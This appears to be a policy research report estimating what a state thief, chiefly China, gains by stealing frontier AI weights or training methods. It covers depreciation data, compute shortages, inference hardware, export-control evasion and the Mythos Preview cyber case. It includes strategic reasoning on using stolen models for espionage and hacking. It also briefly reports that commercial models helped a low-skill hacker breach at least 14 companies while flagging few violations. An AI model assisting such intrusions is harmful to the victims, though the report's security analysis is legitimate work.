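Three to eight months is a defensible estimate of the time a Chinese thief would gain by taking the best American model on its release day, and five or six months is a reasonable single guess. The low end gives weight to the Progress Index, on which the three most recent waits for a Chinese model to catch up were about two, three and five months. The high end rests on the ECI and on CAISI's tests, which found waits of six to nine months for models from 2025. The upper half of the range is more likely if the thief wants the model for difficult work like that in the private tests, and the lower half is more likely if it wants the model for everyday coding. A theft on 5 December would gain about a month less, because Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, had already been out for nearly four weeks.

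A thief who takes an unreleased model also gains the time it would have stayed inside the company. If that delay is six weeks to four months, the range rises to roughly five to 12 months, and the case of Mythos Preview suggests eight or more. This assumes that the thief takes the model as soon as the company's staff can use it, and that Chinese companies have no equally good unreleased models. If they hold their best models back for two months, the range falls to three to ten months.

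## Whether weights or know-how age faster

A spy might want to steal a frontier model's weights or the developer's know-how for training the next model. Market data suggest that the weights lose their value to the developer much faster than the know-how does. But a thief's position differs from the developer's, and some thieves would still gain more by taking the weights.

### How quickly customers leave an old model

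*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) contains the only direct measurement so far of how fast models lose value. It uses sales records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. OpenRouter's customers mostly build applications, and they can switch models by changing one piece of text in their program. The researchers reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, largely from archived copies of the site's public rankings.

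Each model version is a fixed set of weights that doesn't wear out, so it can lose value only through obsolescence. This makes its loss of value unusually easy to study. A used truck loses value partly because it wears out and partly because better trucks appear, and economists struggle to separate the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues tracked each version's share of the marketplace's revenue, starting four weeks after its launch to give customers time to adopt it. They counted a version as frontier if it was in the top tenth for capability when it went on sale. The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks, and about 96% within a year.

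Newer versions from competing developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how loyal the researchers assumed customers to be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, earned more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although competitors also launched comparable models in those weeks. Price cuts had little effect, because developers rarely change a version's price after launch.

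### A formula for the decline

The researchers measure losses in log points, which suit quantities that shrink by a steady percentage. A loss of x log points leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the original, so a loss of one log point leaves about 37%.

Their formula assumes that customers choose by capability and price, with some random variation in taste. At a given price, a version with capability k then gets a share proportional to e^(θk), where θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. If competing models gain g units of capability a year while the old version stays the same, its share falls by θg log points a year relative to theirs. Measured against the whole market, the decline is slightly slower:

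decay = θ(1 − s)g.

Here s is the version's own market share. It makes little difference, because the average frontier version has only 1.6% of the market.

One unit of capability is one standard deviation among the models on sale. Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74, so a model one unit more capable gets about 15 times the share. The frontier advances by 1.03 units a year, so the formula implies that a version's share falls by 2.8 log points a year. Versions still on sale after a year had actually lost 2.6 log points to other models. The central estimate of a version's total loss, which also allows for versions that developers withdrew earlier, is 3.2 log points a year, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 3.6. That range would leave a version with between 3% and 9% of its original share after a year.

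The formula also predicts faster decay in uses where customers care more about capability. For several uses, the table compares how long a frontier version takes to lose half its share of traffic with the time the formula implies.

| Use | Share of traffic | θ | Measured half-life | Half-life from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 3.0 | 9 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 2.1 | 14 weeks | 17 weeks |
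| Science | 10% | 1.7 | 15 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 2.2 | 29 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | 1.8 | no decay | 22 weeks |
| Health | 1% | 1.6 | 38 weeks | 22 weeks |

Across all twelve uses, the formula is about right on average, but it is far off for role-play, health and translation. Zhang and colleagues explain that customers in these uses keep adopting a version for most of its first year, which hides some of the later decline. Their figures for the year after each version's peak imply half-lives of about 7 weeks in programming, 12 weeks in role-play and 14 months in translation. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline somewhat, since a peak is partly luck. Still, these half-lives suggest that role-play users abandon old models almost as readily as other customers do, while translation users keep them much longer.

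### Why a state would see it differently

Market share shows how a model ranks among customers who can easily switch, and who will do so for a small improvement if the better model costs about the same. In the 12 weeks it takes a version to lose half its revenue share, the highest score on the ECI rises by about 3 points, which is close to the smallest difference the index can detect. A spy agency that uses a stolen model to translate intercepted messages would hardly notice that difference.

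Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, median revenue in dollars was down by only 8%. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so a much smaller share of it was worth nearly as much money. Prices had hardly changed, so customers were still using these versions almost as much as before.

That figure probably overstates how well old models keep their revenue. It leaves out versions that developers had already withdrawn, and OpenRouter grew faster than the industry's largest companies. If its market had grown only as fast as the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the median version would have kept 22% to 33% of its original revenue, which is still far more than the 4% suggested by market share.

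OpenRouter's customers also switch models unusually quickly. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which Zhang and colleagues expect to change models more slowly. Government agencies probably resemble those companies, since they often have to test and approve new software before using it. Developers shut down model versions after a median of 16 months, whereas a thief could keep running a stolen copy.

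The 12-week half-life is therefore a poor estimate of how quickly a stolen model becomes useless to a state. It is more informative when the thief's model has to compete directly with newer ones.

### The falling cost of an equal model

A stolen model also saves the thief the cost of training an equal one, and that saving shrinks as training becomes cheaper. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The cost fell because chips became cheaper and better methods needed less computing power for the same result.

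"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of improvements in training efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets can move further ahead. Suppose a new ability requires more compute than anyone can afford. As training becomes more efficient, the biggest spender gets the ability first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual, by which time the biggest spender has something much better.

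Both effects reduce the value of a stolen model. The access effect shortens the time until the thief could train an equal model itself, while the performance effect helps the victim's next model outperform the copy. Pilz and colleagues note, however, that leaders stop pulling ahead once a task has little room for improvement. For instance, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. On a task like that, a stolen model would never fall far behind the best, but the thief could also soon get an equally good one without stealing it.

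The rate at which training costs are falling is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold improvement each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

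Recent estimates are often higher, partly because they try to include the training that follows a model's first, largest stage. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also have a median of about tenfold, but they range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method unreliable.

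The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, looked specifically at how quickly others could match an existing model. For each of several capability levels, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached that level with less compute than any before. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the analysis combined the levels. A commenter on the full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, considered this an overestimate but agreed that threefold a year was too low. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year.

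The table applies three of these rates to a model that cost $300 million to train. The figures would be even lower if they accounted for falling chip prices.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Cost after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $228 million | $173 million | $100 million |
| 10 times | $169 million | $95 million | $30 million |
| 60 times | $108 million | $39 million | $5 million |

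At the middle rate, the cost halves about every three and a half months, so a stolen model loses more than two thirds of its replacement value in six months. Replacement value measures only money, though. It matters little to a state that wants to use the model now that an equal one will cost $95 million in six months. A state that only wants answers of a certain quality may be able to buy them, and their price is also falling, by a factor of five to ten a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

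The savings in the table also require good data and up-to-date methods, and perhaps a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In one of the paper's comparisons, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. These experiments were tiny by today's standards, so it is unclear how well the pattern holds for frontier models. If it holds, training costs will fall more slowly for a thief with few chips.

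Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should need 12 months to match the leader's current model if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and 25 months if it improves threefold. But Chinese models trailed by only seven months on average in Epoch AI's comparison. The gap may be shorter because the strongest Chinese companies have more compute than MiniMax and Zhipu, or because followers improve their efficiency unusually fast, for example through distillation.

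### How long a developer's know-how lasts

Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure how long a developer's know-how keeps it ahead. They found 47 occasions when a new release clearly improved a developer's position relative to the average of the five leading developers. The typical gain was 0.51 standard deviations of capability in the month of the release, falling to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. The later figures include the effect of any newer models the developer released in the meantime.

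In several versions of this analysis, a developer's lead shrinks by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, which leaves 50% to 61% of it after a year. A single model version loses 3.2 log points and keeps about 4% of its revenue share. The figure for know-how is much less certain. The main version gave 0.74 log points, with a 90% interval from 0.17 to 1.42, so a developer might keep anywhere from 24% to 84% of its lead. The average gains after one month and after twelve imply that 39% remains.

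The contrast between 4% and 50–61% is also misleading, because one figure is a share of revenue and the other is a lead in capability. It is fairer to express both as capability. If a developer gains a lead of 0.51 and then stops releasing models, competitors improving by 1.03 a year will erase it in about six months. Developers that kept working still had a lead of 0.33 at that point and 0.20 after a year. So know-how does outlast a single model, but probably by less than the original figures suggest.

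Stolen know-how should help a thief less than it helps the developer. The developer's lead lasts partly because its staff keep making discoveries, whereas a thief who breaks in once gets only what the staff knew at the time and would need its own researchers to take the work further. The 50% to 61% is therefore better read as an upper limit for a thief than as a forecast.

### Stealing methods instead of weights

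*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, examines how spies might take a developer's methods. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including ways to design and train a model, refine it after the main training, and run it efficiently. The definition excludes finished weights and raw datasets.

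The report argues that some insights are worth more than any single model. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. A company that had stolen this technique before its publication could have made all of its later language models far more useful, even though the theft would not have given it a finished model.

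Methods can also be much easier to steal. An engineer could give away an important idea in a phone call or at a party, while a thief who wants the weights has to copy a very large file from a protected server. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that an insight stays valuable for anywhere from a few weeks to several years, depending on how soon something better replaces it and how soon others discover it themselves.

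They do not try to estimate the value of any particular theft, but the point-months used earlier allow a rough comparison. Suppose that a stolen method cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third. According to the report, better methods have been multiplying the effect of compute by about three a year, and developers have increased the compute itself about fivefold, for a combined growth of 15 times. If that growth produces the ECI's 14 points a year, tripling the effect of compute is worth

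14 × ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 5.7 points.

A thief that steals a method gains 5.7 × (T − 3) point-months, where T is the number of months it would otherwise have taken to learn the method, assuming it needs three months to train a model with it. Stealing the best model's weights gains 28.6 point-months for a thief with a seven-month lag, which a stolen method matches when T is about eight. A method that would have stayed secret for 18 months gains about 85 point-months, roughly three times as much as the weights, while one that would have come out after six months gains only 17. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same stolen method is worth fewer points and has to stay secret for about ten months to match the weights.

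Important methods may not stay secret for long. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeated cycle in which one company makes an advance and others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models. A thief who stole OpenAI's method on the day those models came out and needed three months to use it would have gained about a month on DeepSeek. A thief who stole it during development would have gained more.

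Outsiders could easily notice reasoning because the models took time to think before answering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that other insights, such as a subtle training trick, leave no visible sign in the finished product. These insights are probably the most valuable to steal, since a rival can't learn them by studying the model.

It is hard to tell how much such secrets are worth. The best-measured past gains came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which were published openly. Developers have since become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods may also matter less than they seem to. Epoch AI suggests that most of the recent gains in efficiency may come from better training data, and a thief who stole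 the method for preparing that data might still have to pay to produce it.

The thief also needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method. Chinese companies already train models close to the frontier, so China could benefit from a method that would otherwise stay secret for a year or more. A state without such companies would gain more from the weights, which it could use without training anything, though it might sell a stolen method to someone better equipped. A capable thief would want both, because it could use the stolen model while training a successor with the stolen methods.

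## Running a stolen model with fewer chips

A thief can't use a stolen model until they have loaded it onto suitable chips, powered them and set up software that can handle many requests at once. This work uses up part of the catch-up window. Running a few hundred copies of the model takes little hardware, but running millions takes more chips than most countries have.

### The hardware a copy needs

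Nobody outside the companies knows how large the leading closed models are, so Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the open-weight Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in. Kimi's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, and they fit in the fast memory of three Nvidia GB200 chips.

The chips have to read the model's weights again for every token they generate, but one reading can serve many conversations at once. Running one copy of the model, meaning one session working without a break, therefore takes almost as much hardware as running dozens. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 chips can produce about 400,000 tokens a second in short conversations. Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have to keep much more text in memory. With 128,000 tokens of text per request, output falls about fortyfold, to roughly 10,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 copies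 at 35 tokens a second each.

Older chips can run far fewer AI agents at once. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, Nvidia's GB300 ran 57.5 agents per chip on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the older H200 ran 1.4. The GB300 also ran more than 20 times as many agents per megawatt of power. These figures come from an Artificial Analysis test that replays recorded work by coding agents and finds the most agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. A thief willing to wait longer for answers could run more agents on each old chip.

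The most capable models need even more hardware. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on V4 Pro. Its figures for today's best models imply only 33 to 167 million. An agent on one of those models therefore needs 11 to 57 times as much hardware as one on V4 Pro, so a GB300 would have room for one to five.

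Serving software is a smaller obstacle, since good programs are available for free, but it has to do a lot. When agents' long conversations overflow the chips' memory, for example, the software must keep moving parts of them to ordinary memory or disks and back, according to SemiAnalysis. A thief would have to adapt such a program to a model that no outsider has run before. The thief might also lack the small "draft" model that many developers use to guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this technique raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. A thief who copied only the main model would not get that gain until they trained their own draft model.

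Chinese chips would add to the delay, because their software is bug-prone, unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI. Even two months of setup would waste much of the theft's advantage. But a state that planned the theft could practise beforehand on an open-weight model of similar size, and setup would then probably take only weeks.

### Ord's argument that theft is worth less

Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a change in how AI improves could make model weights less worth stealing. Reports at the time suggested that developers were gaining little from training larger models and getting better results from using more inference, the computing a model does while it answers. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training, so a hundredfold increase in inference would match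 about a 25-fold increase in training.

Suppose this continues, with training staying at the level of GPT-4 while inference grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls every year anyway. The thief would still have to pay to generate the long answers, and if it used the model as widely as companies use their leading models, that would cost far more than the training did.

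Ord's cost formula shows when this holds. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of answers the thief wants and I the number of tokens per answer. Leaving out constants and the later stages of training, the total compute is

ND + dNI.

A thief avoids only the first term, so the theft saves a fraction D / (D + dI) of the total. The table uses Ord's rough value for a GPT-4-level model, D = 10 trillion.

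| Answers wanted | Tokens per answer | Share of total compute the theft saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 99% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 1% |

Making each answer a hundred times longer means the theft is no longer worthwhile for someone who wants ten billion answers, but it hardly matters to someone who wants a million. Ord's appendix makes the related point that a user with a single question could use trillions of tokens on it before the compute became noticeable compared with the compute used for training.

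The argument also counts chips that the thief would have used anyway, because a state without the stolen model would run some other model. The need for chips reduces the gain from theft only if the stolen model needs more of them than the alternative. It may well, since a top model seems to need at least 11 times as much hardware as V4 Pro. A thief with few chips might keep using the alternative for most work and save the stolen model for tasks that the alternative can't do.

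Ord's assumption about training has not held up, since a leading model now costs far more to train than GPT-4 did. His assumption about running costs has held up better. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price of AI output of a given quality was falling by about half each year. But the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more tokens.

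### When the weights carry the results

The main objection to the argument, which Ord raises too, is that a developer can also use inference compute during training, and the finished weights then contain the benefit.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is the clearest example. It had a neural network that suggested good moves and a search procedure that ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The network played better with search than alone, so DeepMind trained it to predict the moves that the search would choose. This made the network stronger, and DeepMind then ran the search again with the improved network. After 40 days of repeating this cycle, the program with search was rated 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network alone was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a professional.

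A thief who copied that network would have had a professional-level player that needed almost no computation per move. The thief would have needed the computationally intensive search only for superhuman play.

Language-model developers can do something similar by having a model reason at length, keeping the best results and training the next model to produce them directly. Ord wasn't sure how far this would work outside fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The better it works, the more a stolen model is worth, because the thief gets the results of that computation without having to do it. Developers can use both approaches, so a stolen model probably has much of the benefit of this computation built in but still needs many chips for its hardest work.

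### How many chips China has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story on the same data, reports that it reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

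Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million, and a separate estimate based on supply is almost the same. Epoch AI's work on smuggling estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts that at roughly a third of all China had, which implies a total nearer 2 million at the end of 2025.

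American export controls cause much of the gap. They restrict sales of the best chips to China and make it harder for Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced, Epoch AI estimates it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Loosening the controls could narrow the gap much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

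Smuggling and renting already weaken export controls. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's computing power. The amount Chinese companies rent is unknown, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

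Running a stolen model on rented chips is risky because the data centre's owner might find it, particularly if the owner is an American company. But a Chinese thief could move its ordinary work to rented chips and run the stolen model on the chips it owns.

China's 10% share probably overstates how many agents it can run. Raw calculating speed is a poor guide because agents also depend on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Much of that extra growth comes from the newest chips, which China finds hardest to get.

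### A tenth of the copies

Suppose the victim has enough chips to run 10 million copies of its best model. A thief with a tenth as many chips of the same kind can run 1 million copies. A copy that never stops runs for as many hours a week as 4.2 full-time employees work.

| | Victim | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 10 million | 1 million |
| Full-time workers with the same total hours | 42 million | 4.2 million |
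| Share of the hours worked by 100 million office workers | 42% | 4.2% |
| Share of all copies needed for a task that takes 300 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

In an economy the size of the United States, which has about 100 million knowledge workers, the victim could add greatly to the work done, while the thief could add only a little. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise argues that China could match American models and still get less economic benefit, because the benefit depends on total computing power.

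Large-scale automated research would also be slower for the thief. If both sides put the same share of their copies to work on it, the thief needs ten months to do the work the victim does in one. Over six months, it would do about 18 days' worth of the victim's work. The difference in results would probably be smaller, since ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as many discoveries, though the thief would also have fewer chips for experiments.

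The thief could instead run as many copies as the victim and give each a tenth of the computation. By Ord's rule, that would be like using a model with a fifth of the training compute. At the rate used earlier for stolen methods, the thief would lose about 8 points on the ECI, or seven months of progress.

A thief can do an intelligence task that needs only 300 copies, such as searching a government's network for weaknesses or reading one ministry's stolen emails, as well as the victim can, because the victim's other 9,999,700 copies don't help with it. At one to five copies per chip, the task takes 60 to 300 GB300s. At tens of thousands of dollars each, these would cost at most a few tens of millions of dollars. If the thief had only H200s and the same ratio between the chips applied, it would need up to about 12,000 of them, which is still less than 1% of China's computing power. Some attacks,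 such as the $1,000 break-ins to Firefox that Bogaart and colleagues described, need even less.

### Which thieves the shortage hurts

A Chinese company with a stolen model could run it at perhaps a tenth of the scale its American developer could, or less if the company's chips were old. The Chinese state could run it at a larger scale by combining several companies' chips. The United States as a whole has about seven times China's computing power, but Epoch AI points out that the leading developers do not hold much of the world's AI computing power, so the gap between China and any single victim is smaller. To close that gap, however, Beijing would have to divert chips that its companies use to serve customers and train their next models.

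The United States and China together hold about 82% of the world's AI computing power, so most other states have far less to work with. A small state could not use a stolen model to transform its economy or to automate research on a large scale. It could probably still find a few hundred chips for espionage or hacking, and the shortage would do little to reduce the model's value for those purposes, apart from the weeks lost in setting it up.

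## Uses that keep their value after the model is overtaken

How long a stolen AI model stays useful depends on what the thief wants to do with it. A company that sells access to a model loses customers when a better one comes out, but a hacker who wants to enter a badly defended network only needs a model that is good enough to do it.

### Being ahead and being able

A stolen model that can help someone do great harm can still help after its developer has released a better one. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Rodriguez asked Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, whether better models limit the value of a stolen one. Nevo agreed that they matter when countries compete to have the most capable AI for economic growth, but was more worried about people who would use a model "to do something terrible".

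A stolen model's value in economic competition depends on how it ranks against other models (competitive value), while its value to someone planning an attack depends only on whether it can perform the tasks the attack requires (ability-based value).

Nevo added that even in competition a theft might give the thief "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise". That was more plausible in 2024, when China was further behind. China would now gain three to eight months, and only a thief that could neither build nor download a good model would gain years.

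In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner similarly separates AI policy goals that concern whoever is at the frontier from those that concern a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Toner adds that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

Nevo's argument needs qualifying, because a theft adds nothing once the thief could get the same ability elsewhere. The catch-up window therefore matters as much as ever for ability-based uses, even though the victim's next model hardly affects them.

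*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their rules. Neither was still a frontier model when the case came to light in June 2026, and Uren thinks the hacker could by then have done the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a user's own machine. A state that had stolen Opus 4.5 in November 2025 could still use it for break-ins like these, but it would no longer need a stolen model to carry them out.

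### Secrets and designs

A thief can also use the model to produce something that stays useful after the model is overtaken, such as a design for a military drone or a collection of another government's secrets. Both may keep their value for years, but the theft contributes differently to each.

Suppose a thief can design a drone in four months with the stolen model, and its own models will be equally good in six months. The theft lets it finish the design after four months instead of ten. The drone may stay in service for 20 years, but the theft only brought it forward by six months, the time the thief's own models needed to catch up. That could matter a great deal in a war but very little otherwise.

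Secrets are different because the chance to collect them may not come again. The other government might repair its network or delete the files before the thief has an equally good model of its own. In that case, stealing the model lets the thief get information it would never otherwise have had, and it keeps that information even if the network is repaired later.

The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, shows how much a spy agency can collect in a limited time. According to Nevo, a group sponsored by Russian intelligence opened a way into 18,000 organisations and had about 14 months of undetected access. It targeted just over 200 of them, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and NATO, and copied very large amounts of information. A person controlled each operation by hand, which may partly explain why the group exploited only about 1% of the organisations open to it, although many of the others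 were probably of little interest. If copies of a stolen model could do the operators' work, such a group could get through many more targets in the same period.

### What a thief would have gained from Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best case for testing these ideas. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the model had already found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when it was announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic offered it only to a few large technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The table lists what a thief with a copy would still have had that others lacked.

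| Date in 2026 | What others could use | What the thief still had over them |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Nothing comparable outside Anthropic | The only copy outside the company, perhaps of a weaker early version |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, at selected companies | Freedom to use it for attacks |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5, with safeguards | More skill at exploiting flaws, and no safeguards |
| 9 June | Mythos 5, slightly better than Mythos Preview | No safeguards |
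| Late July | Kimi K3, open-weight | Much more skill at exploiting flaws and attacking networks |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight | Perhaps more skill at exploiting flaws |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into an index like the ECI. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was about three months ahead, so Mythos Preview's lead over it was worth about three and a half months of progress at the trend rate. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because earlier models were already very good at that.

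Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside testing put GPT-5.5-Cyber level with Mythos at both finding flaws and exploiting them. According to Epoch AI, similar results for the ordinary GPT-5.5 arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and because some benchmarks were too easy for both models to show a difference. A thief who copied the model in February might have got that early version. Its lead over anything the public could use would then have lasted only two months, although the thief would still have had a model without safeguards.

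Attackers who had not stolen a model had to wait for a comparable open-weight one that they could use without safeguards. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking. The lag was four months on short tasks testing single skills and almost seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. For most of 2025, it had been six to ten months.

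As with the general lag, a shorter lag in hacking ability does not necessarily mean a smaller gap. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. An eight-month lag at the slower rate leaves the frontier twice as capable as the follower, while a lag of five and a half months at the faster rate leaves it 2.3 times as capable.

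Open-weight models were still far from matching Mythos Preview that summer. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

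The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. The filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude's answers would learn little about the subject. If that is right, stealing the weights gives a rival an ability it can't easily get through distillation.

That advantage didn't last long, at least for attacks on networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small company network with basic protections, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version that the models had to enter from outside, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts, at a cost of about $42, and Mythos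 5 never did. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks.

A modest difference could easily go undetected in so few attempts, and no one was defending the networks. Still, Mythos 5 is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so a thief who copied Mythos Preview on 7 April probably lost their advantage in attacking networks when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about seven months later.

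China itself may not have had to wait that long. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so the company may have a more dangerous version than the one it published.

The thief may have kept its advantage in exploiting flaws for longer, but AISI did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro on that skill. Two simple forecasts give different dates for when open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview. If open-weight developers repeat Mythos Preview's jump after their usual lag of four to seven months, they should have matched it between August and November 2026. If they instead improve at the old rate, they match it between March and June 2027, four to seven months after the trend for closed models reaches that level in November 2026. The network tests fit the earlier dates, but nobody has published a test of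 exploitation that would settle the question.

The best closed models have also improved. AISI's hardest simulated network contains no deliberate weakness, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into it. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both could. A state that stole one of these models today would gain an ability that no one can yet download. GPT-6 Astra dates from September, so if the usual lag holds, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between January and April 2027. Faisal reports that AISI also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027.

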